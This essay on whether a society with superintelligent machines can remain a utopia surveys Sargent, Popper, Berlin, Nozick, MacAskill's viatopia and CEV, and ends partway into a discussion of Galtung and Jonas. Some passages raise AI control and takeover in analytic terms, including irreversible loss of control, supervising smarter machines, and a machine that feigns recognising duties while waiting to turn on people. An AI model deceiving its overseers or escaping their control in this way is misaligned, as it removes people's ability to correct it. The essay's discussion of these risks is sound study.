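# Utopia with Machines More Capable than Humans: Whether It Can Avoid Becoming a Dystopia, and How to Frame It

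## Utopia, dystopia and machines more capable than people

A utopia is an imagined society that its author describes in some detail and presents as much better than their own. A dystopia is one that its author presents as much worse, though its rulers or members often call it good. Machines have long appeared in both. They do the work, cure the sick and leave people free in the hopeful versions, and also in many of the fearful ones, where something else goes wrong. Whether a society with very capable machines could be a utopia, and stay one, has become a practical question because companies are now trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in all or nearly all domains.

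### Utopia, eutopia, dystopia and anti-utopia

The English statesman Thomas More coined the word "utopia" for a book he published in 1516. It puns on two Greek compounds, *outopia* (no place) and *eutopia* (good place). The sociologist Krishan Kumar, quoted in Martin Sand's *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice* (2024), takes this pun as the essence of utopia, a world that cannot be but where one fervently wishes to live. According to Peter Fitting's *A Short History of Utopian Studies* (2009), people only began to use the word for a literary genre in the nineteenth century.

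The political scientist Lyman Tower Sargent discovered how loose the word "utopia" had become when he set out to write a history of utopian literature in English. He recalls in *Rethinking Utopia and Utopianism* that he found far more of it than he had expected and needed a way to decide what he could reasonably call a utopia. *In Defense of Utopia* (Sargent, 2006) starts from a non-existent society that an author describes in considerable detail and normally places in a particular time and location. The society is a eutopia if the author meant readers of the day to see it as considerably better than their own, and a dystopia if the author meant them to see it as considerably worse. An anti-utopia is one the author meant as a criticism of utopianism or of a particular eutopia. A novel that warns about police states may therefore be a dystopia without being an anti-utopia, which warns readers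 about the people who draw up ideal societies.

Sargent uses "utopia" as the neutral word for all of these, though he admits that standard usage also treats it as a synonym for "eutopia". In everyday speech and most talk about AI, "utopia" means a good place. That has left "eutopia" available as a more technical term. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use it for a very good future that need not be perfect or unique, one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future.

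Scholars disagree about whether a utopia must be perfect. Kumar describes utopia as "impossible perfection". Sargent says the word "perfect" constantly irritates him, because in English it means finished and closed to change, and hardly any utopia fits it. More's Utopians, for example, enslave people for leaving town without permission, and Edward Bellamy wrote a sequel to his utopia *Looking Backward* in which the society had changed. Sargent prefers to think of a utopia as a photograph of a society that has a past and will have a future. On his account, a vision of life with superintelligence can include accidents, quarrels and bad laws and still be a utopia. To refute it, a critic has to do more than find one flaw and show that the society would be little better than the present one, or worse, or better only for some.

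History supports that last possibility best. Sargent observes that colonies produced utopias for the colonists and dystopias for the colonised. The historian Jacob Talmon thought utopianism itself caused such results. In the argument Sargent quotes, utopians take reason as the only guide in human affairs, so it ought to command everybody's consent, as mathematics does. In fact, Talmon says, people reason their way to rival answers, each claimed to be the only valid one, and then only force can decide between them. Sargent grants that there is a case here, but points out that replacing "reason" with "faith and tradition" gives the same result. He concludes that the fault lies in insisting on one utopia as the only correct way to live. Even if Sargent is right, anyone with both a vision and the means to impose it is still a threat to everybody else, and superintelligence would be an unusually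 strong means.

### What superhuman machines change

People had to run the older utopias. The historian J. C. Davis, in a passage that Sargent cites, treats this as a mark of the genre. The utopian accepts that satisfactions are limited, that wants are unlimited and that human beings have deficiencies, and tries to contain them with organisation and sanctions. In a dialogue of 1579, probably by Thomas Nicholas, the sanction for a judge who takes a bribe is to have a leg cut off with a wooden saw. But the people who watch that judge are about as clever as he is, so they can follow his reasoning, ask who paid him, and replace him with one of themselves.

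Superintelligence would disturb both parts of this picture. Its attraction is that it might end much of the scarcity. Sand notes that theories of justice usually treat conditions such as scarcity, human mortality and limited altruism as fixed, and he values technological utopias because they make readers ask whether they are. If there is enough for everyone, the question of how to divide limited goods becomes less pressing. The supervision is the problem, because the members of such a society would depend on something they could not match or fully check.

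The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good about machines that surpass people at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that anybody needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because people would already depend on the machine to tell them how to control it.

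Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, describes the same difficulty in a lecture without assuming an intelligence explosion. She says the qualities a machine would need to fulfil people's hopes would also let it choose not to. In *The automaton chronicles*, Stephen Cave and Dihal (2018) trace the wish for such machines back to the golden handmaidens that the smith-god Hephaestus builds in the *Iliad*, and describe it as a desire for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

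People already rely on things they cannot check, which somewhat weakens the case against relying on superintelligence. Few patients could audit a surgeon, and nobody understands the whole of an economy. But a worried patient can ask a second surgeon, who has the same kind of mind and training as the first and no special reason to cover for a colleague. A society that relied on superintelligence could ask only other machines, or people who could not follow the answer. Weaker machines that people do understand might be able to check the stronger ones. Whether that would work is an open technical question, and much of any AI utopia depends on it.

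A mistake might also be permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that if people switched on a superintelligence before solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, they could never take back control or change the machine's goals. This is a forecast that no experiment could confirm in advance. If it is right, though, the condition on which Sargent defends utopias would not be met. He accepts that a good society may guard itself against radical change as long as ordinary change remains possible, but people who had lost control for good could not themselves correct even a small error.

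No superintelligence existed in late 2026, but AI had advanced enough to make the question less remote. In May 2026 METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tests were no longer reliable for tasks that take skilled people more than 16 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. But Help Net Security reported that month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that a person had still needed to step in on more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours.

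### Four hopes and the fears that come with them

Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They grouped the basic hopes and fears they found into four pairs, each a hope and its parallel fear. *Scary Robots*, in which Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked the British public about the same pairs, explains how each hope can lead to its fear. The table follows that explanation.

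| Hope | Fear | How one leads to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: better medicine and much longer lives | Inhumanity | In pursuit of a longer life a person becomes more machine than human and loses their identity |
| Ease: freedom from drudgery | Obsolescence | The machines that free people from work also put them out of work |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to each other |
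| Dominance: power over others, as a means of security | Uprising | The power that people have built turns on them |

Cave and Dihal write that the notion of control mediates each pair. They seem to mean that the hope lasts while people control the machines and the fear comes true when they do not. In the 2019 survey, as quoted by Cave and colleagues, they add that "the conditions required to fulfil each hope also make a dystopian future possible." The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* summarises four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts. A core theme was how far people's view of AI as good or bad depended on how much control they thought humans had over it. One speaker had analysed a dataset of over 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or its loss, kept recurring in films about AI.

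All of this is evidence of what people imagine, and only in one part of the world. The four pairs come from English-speaking Western works, and the anthropologist Beth Singler remarks in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that young white men write most AI stories, for readers like themselves. Stories also need a conflict, and a machine that escapes human control provides one. The survey therefore cannot show how likely an uprising is. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) quotes the survey team's more modest reason for studying such portrayals, which is that, accurate or not, they form the background assumptions against which people judge the real technology.

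The pairing is still more useful for judging a vision than a plain list of dangers, because it shows where a good thing and a bad thing have the same cause. Ease and obsolescence, for example, both come from machines doing the work, so an author cannot remove obsolescence from a utopia without also changing the ease.

"Control" seems to only partly explain what separates the two columns. It fits uprising well, but dominance is a hope for power over other people, and a machine that obeys its owner perfectly is a threat to them. Obsolescence and alienation do not require any machine to disobey. Three older stories in which the machines do not revolt illustrate this.

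### Butler, Forster and Huxley

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), whose title is roughly "nowhere" spelt backwards, takes its narrator to a country without modern machinery. Centuries earlier, a professor there had argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants, that many people already spent their lives tending them, and that machines would end up as the masters. After a long civil war, the opponents of machinery won and destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. The Erewhonians kept control by giving up the benefits of those machines. Butler does not suggest that this made them wise, since they punish illness as a crime.

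In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, each alone in a small room where the Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. They find direct contact with other people distasteful, and they worship the Machine, though no one understands the whole of it any more. The Machine never turns against them, but it begins to wear out. When the music stutters and the air grows foul, they complain, then get used to the faults. Eventually the apparatus that should carry out repairs breaks too, and the inhabitants die because they have lost the ability to live without the Machine.

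The World State in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) controls people without superhuman machines. It grows them in bottles, conditions each caste to like its work, and hands out a drug, soma, for any remaining unhappiness. Mustapha Mond, one of its rulers, explains that the state could easily shorten the working day, but that a four-hour day in Ireland led to unrest and a sharp rise in soma use. Control is complete throughout the novel, and most of the inhabitants are content. Readers who call this society a dystopia have to object to something other than unhappiness, which is harder than explaining what is wrong with a robot army.

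### Three questions and five ways of failing

"Can it avoid becoming a dystopia?" runs together three questions, and they need not have the same answer.

One question is whether the imagined world is coherent. A vision can promise things that nobody could have together, such as freedom from all necessary work and the satisfaction of being needed, or total safety and real adventure. If the promises conflict, better engineering will not help, and the author has to give something up. People can settle a fair amount of this by argument before anyone builds anything.

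Another question is whether the world would stay good. Sargent's photograph illustrates the problem, because a picture of a happy society on one afternoon doesn't show what will happen to it over the next fifty years. The machines or their owners might change, or the inhabitants might slowly lose the skills and habits that kept the place decent. The answer depends on institutions and on technical facts about the machines, both of which can be studied with evidence.

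The remaining question is whether people could reach such a world in an acceptable way. Even if a society would be coherent and stable, the transition to it may harm people who never agreed to the risk. Sargent thinks the desire for a better life usually becomes dangerous at this point, when somebody limits it to a select group and treats it as acceptable to neglect, harm or even kill everyone else for the sake of the goal.

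Arguments about AI utopias often go unresolved because the two sides are answering different questions. An enthusiast describes a world without disease, a critic replies that the companies building the machines are reckless, and both may be right.

These questions include five ways a utopia could fail. First, people may lose power, either to the machines or to the few who command them. This can happen even under kind rulers, as in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent machines called Minds govern. Second, people may lose purpose, because the machines do everything better and nothing people do is needed any more. Mond's experiment in Ireland is a fictional example of this, but it raises real questions about leisure.

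The usual way to test whether a society is good is to ask the people who live in it. If whoever runs the society can shape what its members want, this test is uninformative, because their satisfaction shows only that the shaping worked.

Unnoticed wrongs are harder to look for. Thomas More included slavery in his Utopia, and the colonists in Sargent's example lived well beside people they did not count. A society with superintelligence might similarly wrong digital minds, which run on computers and may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Fulfilling the old wish for servants with superhuman abilities and subhuman status could be such a wrong if the servants can suffer.

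The fifth failure is an unjust path to the finished society. No description of that society will reveal it, so one has to ask what happened on the way, who took the risks and who chose them. The other four failures can overlap. *Brave New World* has manufactured wants, and everyone except the Controllers has also lost power, so fixing one fault could leave the other in place.

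## What kind of vision to state: an end state, a framework or a stage on the way

Someone who wants to describe a good future with superintelligence must first decide how much of it to describe. In an end-state vision, the author describes the finished good society, as Thomas More did in Utopia, down to the clothes. In a framework vision, the author sets only the rules under which people can build and leave different societies, without predicting which ones they will choose. An author can also describe a stage on the way, a condition of society from which people would be well placed to decide where to go next. Or they can offer no vision and recommend fixing whatever is worst today.

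### Popper and Berlin against the finished society

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in 1947, began with the reasoning that he thought led well-meaning people to utopianism. An action is rational only if it serves some end. Politics consists of actions, so a rational politician has to settle the ultimate end first, which means the ideal state, and then plan a route to it. Popper found this reasoning attractive and thought that it led to violence:

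1. Science cannot choose between ultimate ends. Physics helps people to build a plough or an atomic bomb but cannot tell them whether they should.
2. People will therefore go on disagreeing about the ideal state, and some of their disagreements will be like those between religions.
3. A plan for the whole of society needs one aim. Whoever carries it out has to convert the people who have other aims, or crush them.
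4. The work takes a long time, and people's ideas change while it goes on. If the planners change the aim as well, they may find that their earlier steps led away from the new one.
5. To keep the aim constant, they have to suppress criticism, by propaganda or by force.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds a practical problem from Popper's longer books. Large changes have large, unforeseen effects, and planners who have silenced their critics no longer hear about them, so they end up improvising. When people do not fit the new institutions, the planners try to remake the people.

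The first step is weaker than it looks. Popper admits that argument can help people choose ends even though science cannot, and he makes such an argument himself when he tells them not to choose utopian ones. But his case requires only that some disagreement about ends remain. The third step matters more, and it applies only when somebody means to carry out the vision on everyone's behalf and has the power to enforce it. Popper says he does not object to political ideals as such, and he sees no reason why an international court and police force should fail.

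Superintelligence would weaken this argument in one way and strengthen it in another. It might foresee consequences that human planners miss, which would weaken the practical objection. But it could not choose the planners' end for them unless there are moral truths for it to discover, and it would make suppressing critics much easier.

Isaiah Berlin's objection to a perfect society would hold even if everybody agreed on one. Berlin (1988) argued in *On the pursuit of the ideal* that genuine values conflict, so no society can realise all of them. A town that leaves every parent free to spend what they like on schooling will not give every child an equal start. Whether the town chooses freedom or equality, it gives up something good, because no arrangement can preserve both. Berlin concludes that the notion of a perfect society is "incoherent, at any rate in terrestrial terms" (quoted in *The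 One and the Many*, First Things).

First Things points out that Berlin usually leaves out that last qualification. It matters here because people expect superintelligence to change the terrestrial terms. Some conflicts between values come from shortage. A hospital with enough kidneys does not have to choose between the sickest patient and the one who has waited longest. Other conflicts would remain however wealthy a society became. Only one person can come first in a race, and parents cannot both raise a child firmly in their faith and leave the question entirely open. Berlin therefore refutes a vision that promises everything, but a utopia need not be perfect, and an author can meet his objection by saying which goods the society would give up. It is harder to answer his practical fear that people who believe all conflicts will end in a final harmony may accept almost any sacrifice for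 it, or impose one on others.

### Repairing one thing at a time

Popper proposed instead that governments attack concrete evils directly, for example by fighting poverty with a minimum income and disease with hospitals and medical schools. He thought that people could agree about evils much more easily than about ideals, because the evils are already here and the people who suffer from them can describe them. In his method, which he called piecemeal engineering, reformers change one institution at a time, watch what happens and correct their mistakes. The futurist Kevin Kelly uses the word "protopia" for a similar idea, steady small improvement without a final goal.

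MacAskill replies to both in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, the research group where he works. He sees a lot of merit in protopianism, but he expects the transition to superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once. He thinks a policy of solving the most urgent problem gives people no way to prioritise among them, and might encourage short-term gains at the expense of the long term.

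This criticism of Popper is partly unfair, because he did have a rule for ranking problems, which was to reduce suffering first and leave happiness to private effort. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this negative utilitarianism. He also considered future dangers, and in the 1947 address he worried that the new weapons might destroy civilisation within ten years. The better objection is that piecemeal engineering needs time. It works by trial and error, so reformers need to survive their errors and see the result of one change before they make the next.

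In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, MacAskill asks listeners to imagine that the technical progress of the century after 1925 had taken ten years, while people thought and governed at their usual speed. Three months would have passed between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Nobody knows whether AI will speed progress up this much. If it did, reformers would still be studying the effects of one change when several more arrived, and some errors might be impossible to correct.

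### Nozick's framework and the right to leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick instead concluded from people's disagreement that anyone who tries to design the best society wrongly assumes that the same society is best for everybody. He says that the world he would most prefer "will not be precisely the one you would choose" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia*, 2023).

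He begins with a thought experiment in which you could create any world by imagining it, but everyone in it could leave for a world they imagined themselves. If you imagined a world in which you were an adored king, your subjects would soon leave for worlds without you. The worlds that lasted would be those whose members could not think of a better one that other people would also stay in.

Real people cannot create worlds, so Nozick proposes the nearest equivalent, a single framework in which people form communities, try them out and leave the ones they dislike. A community could be as strict as a monastery, as long as its members had joined freely and could leave. Nozick calls this process a filter device, which can start from many bad guesses and remove them. He contrasts it with a design device, which requires knowing in advance which society is best. The state that runs the framework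 does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. Nozick had argued earlier in the book that no larger state was justified, and *E pluribus plurum* notes that he presents the two arguments as independent.

The proposal deals well with Popper's third step, since people with different aims no longer have to convert or crush one another. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, describes a modern version. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as able as a person at most tasks.) The central commitment of this version is that nobody, however wise or capable, may impose their values on others, and the right to leave protects people against this.

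How well the right to leave protects people depends first on how hard it is to leave. In the thought experiment, people lose nothing by leaving. In practice, a person who leaves a community may lose a home, a language and most of their friends. Superintelligence could pay for a new home and translate the language, but it could not remove the pain of leaving family. It might also make leaving harder if people came to depend on it. Most of the people in Forster's story could not have used a right to leave, because they had lost the ability to live without the Machine.

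Children born into a community never chose to join it. They can use a right to leave only if they know there are other places to go, and a community might raise them not to know. The framework could require every community to teach its children about the alternatives, but some communities exist largely to keep those alternatives out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reports that Nozick, in his later work, held that a society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights, which are rights against interference. A child's right to learn about other ways of life does not seem to be one. It seems the framework must either require more than Nozick allowed or let some communities keep the members born into them by keeping them ignorant.

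Somebody also has to act when a community stops its members from leaving. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* describes Nozick's framework as a state monopoly on violence that exists to let people form new communities freely. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that whatever enforces the right to leave has to be able to override every community, so nobody can be free to leave the enforcer. People who want a framework in order to avoid choosing an end state still have to choose one for this part of society. They can make it less final by allowing amendments with a high threshold, as most constitutions do, but if the threshold is high enough, the rule is permanent in practice.

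The hardest case is a large gap in ability. Nozick imagined people of roughly equal powers, any of whom could leave. A superintelligence, or a group that commanded one, might be able to stop anybody from leaving, or might own everything outside. Even without coercion, the communities that grew or persuaded fastest could crowd out the rest until people had little left to choose between. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* mentions a stranger problem in a note. The makers of digital minds could build them never to want to leave, however badly their lives went, so their staying would be no evidence that they were content. To rule this out, the enforcer would have to regulate which minds people may create, which is a much broader role than protecting people against theft.

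Nozick's framework is still a good way to handle disagreement between people who can look after themselves. Once superintelligence exists, however, the framework depends almost entirely on its enforcer, and Nozick's minimal state looks too small to enforce it.

### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill himself proposes describing a stage on the way, which he calls viatopia. In Forethought's essay, the word means an intermediate state in which society is already on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will contain. People can often recognise a good intermediate point without knowing the destination. Walkers lost in the wilderness know to climb to higher ground, and a teenager with no career in mind can still see that an education will keep choices open.

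MacAskill's idea of viatopia grew out of the long reflection, which he and the philosopher Toby Ord had promoted earlier. In a long reflection, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend perhaps a very long time debating what a good life and a good society are before doing anything permanent. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible viatopia among several.

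To say what the others have in common, he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that a rational person wants whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's societal primary goods are things that would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
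- the ability to coordinate so as to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off
- the ability to reap gains from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. Its decision-making should help people achieve what they value, and the whole arrangement should be hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional. In conversation with the podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026), he compared the approach to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a process of deliberation and left the outcome open. The precedent is mixed, because the Constitution also protected slavery, which Americans ended only after a civil war.

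The most damaging objection is to the idea that people can reach safety first and make irreversible choices later. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that a state of negligible existential risk would very likely require large irreversible decisions about world government, the settlement of space, the enhancement of human minds and the use of AI, which are the decisions the reflection was meant to consider. A defender can answer that people should prefer the safety measures that are easier to undo. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a world government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also stop people from abolishing it.

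Somebody would also have to decide when the reflection had finished. A single body with that power would effectively choose the future, but if nobody had it, the choice would fall to the first group to lose patience. A reader commenting on the essay in Forethought's newsletter suggested never finishing, so that society would always treat its answer as provisional. Nobody would then have to decide when to stop, but permanent openness would become an end state instead of a stage on the way, and it would rule out anything good that requires a lasting commitment.

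The reflection might also make people's values worse. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that if slavery was abolished and democracy arose by luck, a thousand years of further debate might undo both. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not generally a random walk, because what is right is one of the things that influence people's beliefs. His reply depends on good arguments having an advantage in the long run, and a group with very persuasive machines could remove that advantage.

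The definition also raises a difficulty, because judging whether a society is on track for a near-best future requires some idea of what that future would contain. The goods on the list are useful whatever future a society wants, but if excellent futures are a narrow target, a society could have every one of those goods and still miss it. MacAskill can accept this, since he includes reflection on values for that reason. Even so, a viatopian has to say something about ends.

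Markets could be an important part of a viatopia, but somebody would still have to decide who starts with what. An economist might propose that governments just prevent a monopoly of superintelligence, tax the harms that companies cause to others, and let a good future emerge from the market without anybody designing it. The usual support for this is the first theorem of welfare economics, under which a competitive market in ideal conditions reaches a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. But an economy in which one person owns nearly everything and billions are poor can also meet that description. Under a second theorem, a market can reach any efficient outcome, including a fair one, if a government first transfers wealth in the right way. The fairness of that outcome depends mostly on the transfer, which is a political decision.

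### Handing the reflection to a machine

Another reader of the newsletter asked whether a safe superintelligence would answer these questions much better than people could. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes how it would work. The machine would extrapolate people's wishes instead of acting on what they say they want. It would work out what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would then look for coherence, which means wishes that people strongly agree on and few strongly object to.

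Yudkowsky called CEV an initial dynamic. It was meant to move humanity to whatever arrangement people would want next, not to produce a final society. As a precaution, the machine would need strong agreement before acting, but much less before refusing to do something people would predictably regret. If it found no coherence, it was supposed to fail visibly. A "Last Judge" could review the outcome and veto it, and the makers could halt the process before anything irrevocable happened.

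CEV and the long reflection both put the thinking before the commitment. The main difference is that in CEV a machine does the thinking. It could finish quickly, so people would not have to keep the world stable for centuries while they argued. But they could not follow the machine's reasoning, so nobody could check in advance whether the extrapolated wishes were really theirs or a slightly different set that the machine preferred. The veto helps only if the judge can understand what they are judging, and the judge would be in the same position as anyone else who supervises a machine much cleverer than themselves.

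The programmers would also have to make some of the largest moral choices before the machine started, such as whose wishes count and whether animals or digital minds have a vote. A decentralised version avoids some of this by giving each person an AI that extrapolates their wishes and bargains with other people's AIs. It spreads power more widely, but it has no way to catch a mistake that everybody is making. For example, if each AI had faithfully represented a Roman citizen, the bargain would probably have kept slavery.

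### Five clusters of visions

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts the hopeful proposals into five rough clusters, three of which the arguments above have already covered.

| Cluster | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | Great wealth and cheap bargaining make cooperation pay better than conflict | Nobody gains a decisive advantage first, and defence is cheaper than attack |
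| Liberal pluralism | Communities pursue different ideals under a framework that protects exit | Weaker parties can still leave |
| Waypoint futures | People keep their options open and reflect, as in viatopia or the long reflection | Learning more is worth the delay |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity accepts a limited share of the universe in a deal with its AI successors | The AIs have some reason to offer the deal and keep it |
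| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want on reflection, as in CEV | It can do so without distorting their wishes |

These are ingredients that an author can combine. People might reflect for a century, for example, and then settle on permanent pluralism.

The survey's most useful distinction is between a destination and a generator. A cosmic bargain is a destination because it fixes the structure of the future, and it succeeds only if people reach that structure. Pluralism and viatopia are generators. They specify conditions or a process, and they can succeed even if the resulting world looks unfamiliar, provided that people can still correct its course. A generator suits an author who doubts their own values, but it is not neutral, because "nobody may impose their values" is itself a value, and a believer in a single true way of life loses under it. The survey accepts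 this and still prefers pluralism, arguing that if people have to make one thing permanent, it should be the rule that leaves the most options open.

Much of the disagreement between the clusters comes from beliefs that have little to do with what a good society is. Someone who expects cheap and very destructive weapons will tolerate more concentrated power. Someone who thinks a capable reasoner could discover moral truths will find CEV more attractive than someone who thinks there are none. Stating these beliefs alongside a vision can save readers a lot of arguing. The survey is narrow, since nearly all its material comes from AI safety, effective altruism and analytic philosophy. Most of the visions in it also skip the transition, the dangerous period before any of them is in place.

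### One decision under each kind of vision

MacAskill's example of a choice that piecemeal reform cannot settle is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases and create abundance as fast as possible, or to slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate.

An author who starts from an end state will judge how fast to proceed by that end. One who envisions a society without disease will see every year of delay as a waste of lives, while one who envisions a society at peace may see speed as reckless. They share no standard for settling the disagreement, so whichever side controls the machines will win the argument by default.

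Popper regards disease as a concrete evil and insists that no generation should suffer for the sake of later ones. Since the sick are alive now, both views favour speed. But his method requires changes small enough to correct, and a sudden leap to superintelligence would be too large. A consistent Popperian would probably push hard on medical tools and clinical trials without building superintelligence. That is sensible if people can have the medical advances without superintelligence. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* doubts that a world in which AI cures cancer and changes little else would last, because somebody would develop AI further.

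Under Nozick's framework, each community could choose how fast to develop new technology. This would work for a risky drug that only volunteers take. But if one community built a superintelligence and lost control of it, its cautious neighbors could not escape the consequences. The enforcer would have to set a speed limit for everyone, which is the kind of decision the framework was supposed to leave to communities.

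Believers in abundance seem to have a reason to hurry, since wealth is what makes cooperation attractive. Yet they also assume that nobody gains a decisive advantage before the means of coordination exist, so they need coordination to arrive first or at the same time. Anyone who expects a cosmic bargain has a simpler case for delay, because part of humanity's leverage is that it can still decline to release the machines, and a race would use that leverage up. CEV can't help people decide whether to build a machine capable of the extrapolation, because they would have to build it before they could consult it.

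Defenders of the long reflection favour slowing down, and they should admit that people will die of diseases that a faster world might have cured. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill also recommends slowing an intelligence explosion, but suggests that growth of around 10% a year would be good. He adds that even if AI invented thousands of drugs, researchers would still have to test them on people and get them through regulators. Past some point, faster AI would mostly add to the drugs waiting for trials, so a moderate slowdown might delay cures by less than it seems.

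Part of the choice may also be avoidable. Tools that help people forecast, negotiate and check whether others keep their promises would be useful in nearly all the clusters, and developers could speed up work on these tools without speeding up everything else.

Viatopia does not settle how to weigh faster technological progress against catastrophic risk. MacAskill's list of societal primary goods includes both technological capability and very low catastrophic risk, but does not rank them. His preference for keeping options open suggests putting low risk first, because a society that delays a cure can still develop it later, while one that loses control of a superintelligence may never regain it. But for a patient who dies during the delay, the loss is also permanent. A viatopian still has to say how much risk of permanent loss justifies how many deaths now, which the preference for keeping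 options open does not determine.

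## Whether to put security or thriving first

MacAskill's viatopia leaves open how to weigh safety against benefit, and anyone describing an end state or a framework faces the same choice. Putting security first means promising above all that nothing terrible and permanent will happen. Putting thriving first means promising a life far better than the present one, with safety as one of its requirements. The order affects what a society works on and what it tolerates. Peace researchers have argued about a similar pair of aims since the 1960s.

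### Galtung's two kinds of peace

Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped found peace research, distinguished two kinds of peace in a 1964 editorial. Negative peace is the absence of violence and war, and positive peace is "the integration of human society" (quoted in Grewal 2024, *Johan Galtung*). A society can have either without the other. Galtung also asked researchers in the editorial to "generate visions of new worlds" (quoted in PRIO's *Johan Galtung at 90*), so his project was closer to utopian writing than the word "peace" might suggest.

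By 1969 Galtung had changed his mind about positive peace. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung (1969) defined violence as whatever keeps people's physical and mental condition below what it could be. A death from tuberculosis today is violence because the medicine exists, but in the eighteenth century it was hardly violence, because it may well have been unavoidable. He called violence personal when somebody commits it, as when a husband beats his wife, and structural when it comes from the way a society distributes power, as when a million husbands keep a million wives ignorant. Negative peace then meant the absence of personal violence, and positive peace the absence of structural violence, or social justice, which he glossed as an "egalitarian distribution of power and resources".

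Neither version of positive peace is about happiness. Galtung complained in a note that human rights, as people usually understand them, are compatible with rulers who share out everything equally except the power to decide who gets what. A superintelligence that gave everyone the same generous income but made all the decisions would fail his test, however happy the income made them.

Galtung refused to rank the two kinds of peace, comparing the question to whether medical research should focus on cancer or heart disease. He thought that people who care only about stopping personal violence come to accept "law and order" societies, where the violence stays hidden until the order breaks down, while people who care only about justice come to accept killing for its sake. In Grewal's reading, Galtung later came to see positive peace as the higher ideal because it prevents violence instead of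 just ending it.

Writers on AI have come close to Galtung's pair without quite applying it to superhuman machines. *AI Risks for Sustainable Peace*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, starts from negative peace but deals with present-day systems. In one of its examples, an automated welfare check refuses help to a family in acute need because the family's circumstances match no category, and the official in charge has little discretion to overrule it. This is close to structural violence, because the family is harmed although nobody has attacked it. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) instead uses Immanuel Kant's distinction between an armistice and a peace. An armistice is a strategic balance that each side keeps because it would gain nothing by breaking it, while a peace rests on duties that bind both sides. An armistice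 with a superintelligence looks fragile, because it would last only while people could still make breaking it against the machine's interests. But a peace would require a machine that really recognised duties, and people might find it hard to tell such a machine from one that was waiting until it could safely turn on them.

Security is only roughly analogous to negative peace, and thriving to positive peace. Galtung's refusal to rank the two kinds of peace is easier to defend for wars than for extinction, because most wars leave survivors who can later make a fairer settlement. Thriving also covers more than the justice that defines positive peace, since a society could share power and resources equally and still be dull, lonely or pointless.

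The analogy is more helpful for abundance. Galtung noted that making something new possible raises what people could have. If a superintelligence discovered a treatment for ageing and its owners kept it for themselves, deaths from ageing, previously nobody's fault, would count as violence by his definition. A vision of utopia that consists only of new capabilities could therefore describe a less peaceful society than the present one.

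### The case for security

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the strictest argument for putting security first in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), which he wrote partly against the utopian Marxism of Ernst Bloch. He argued that when an action might affect all of humanity and the forecasts disagree, people should give more weight to the worse forecast. He gave three reasons. Evolution can make mistakes because its steps are small, but modern technology takes large steps quickly. People can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. And nobody has the right to risk the existence of humanity, including people not yet born, for a possible improvement.

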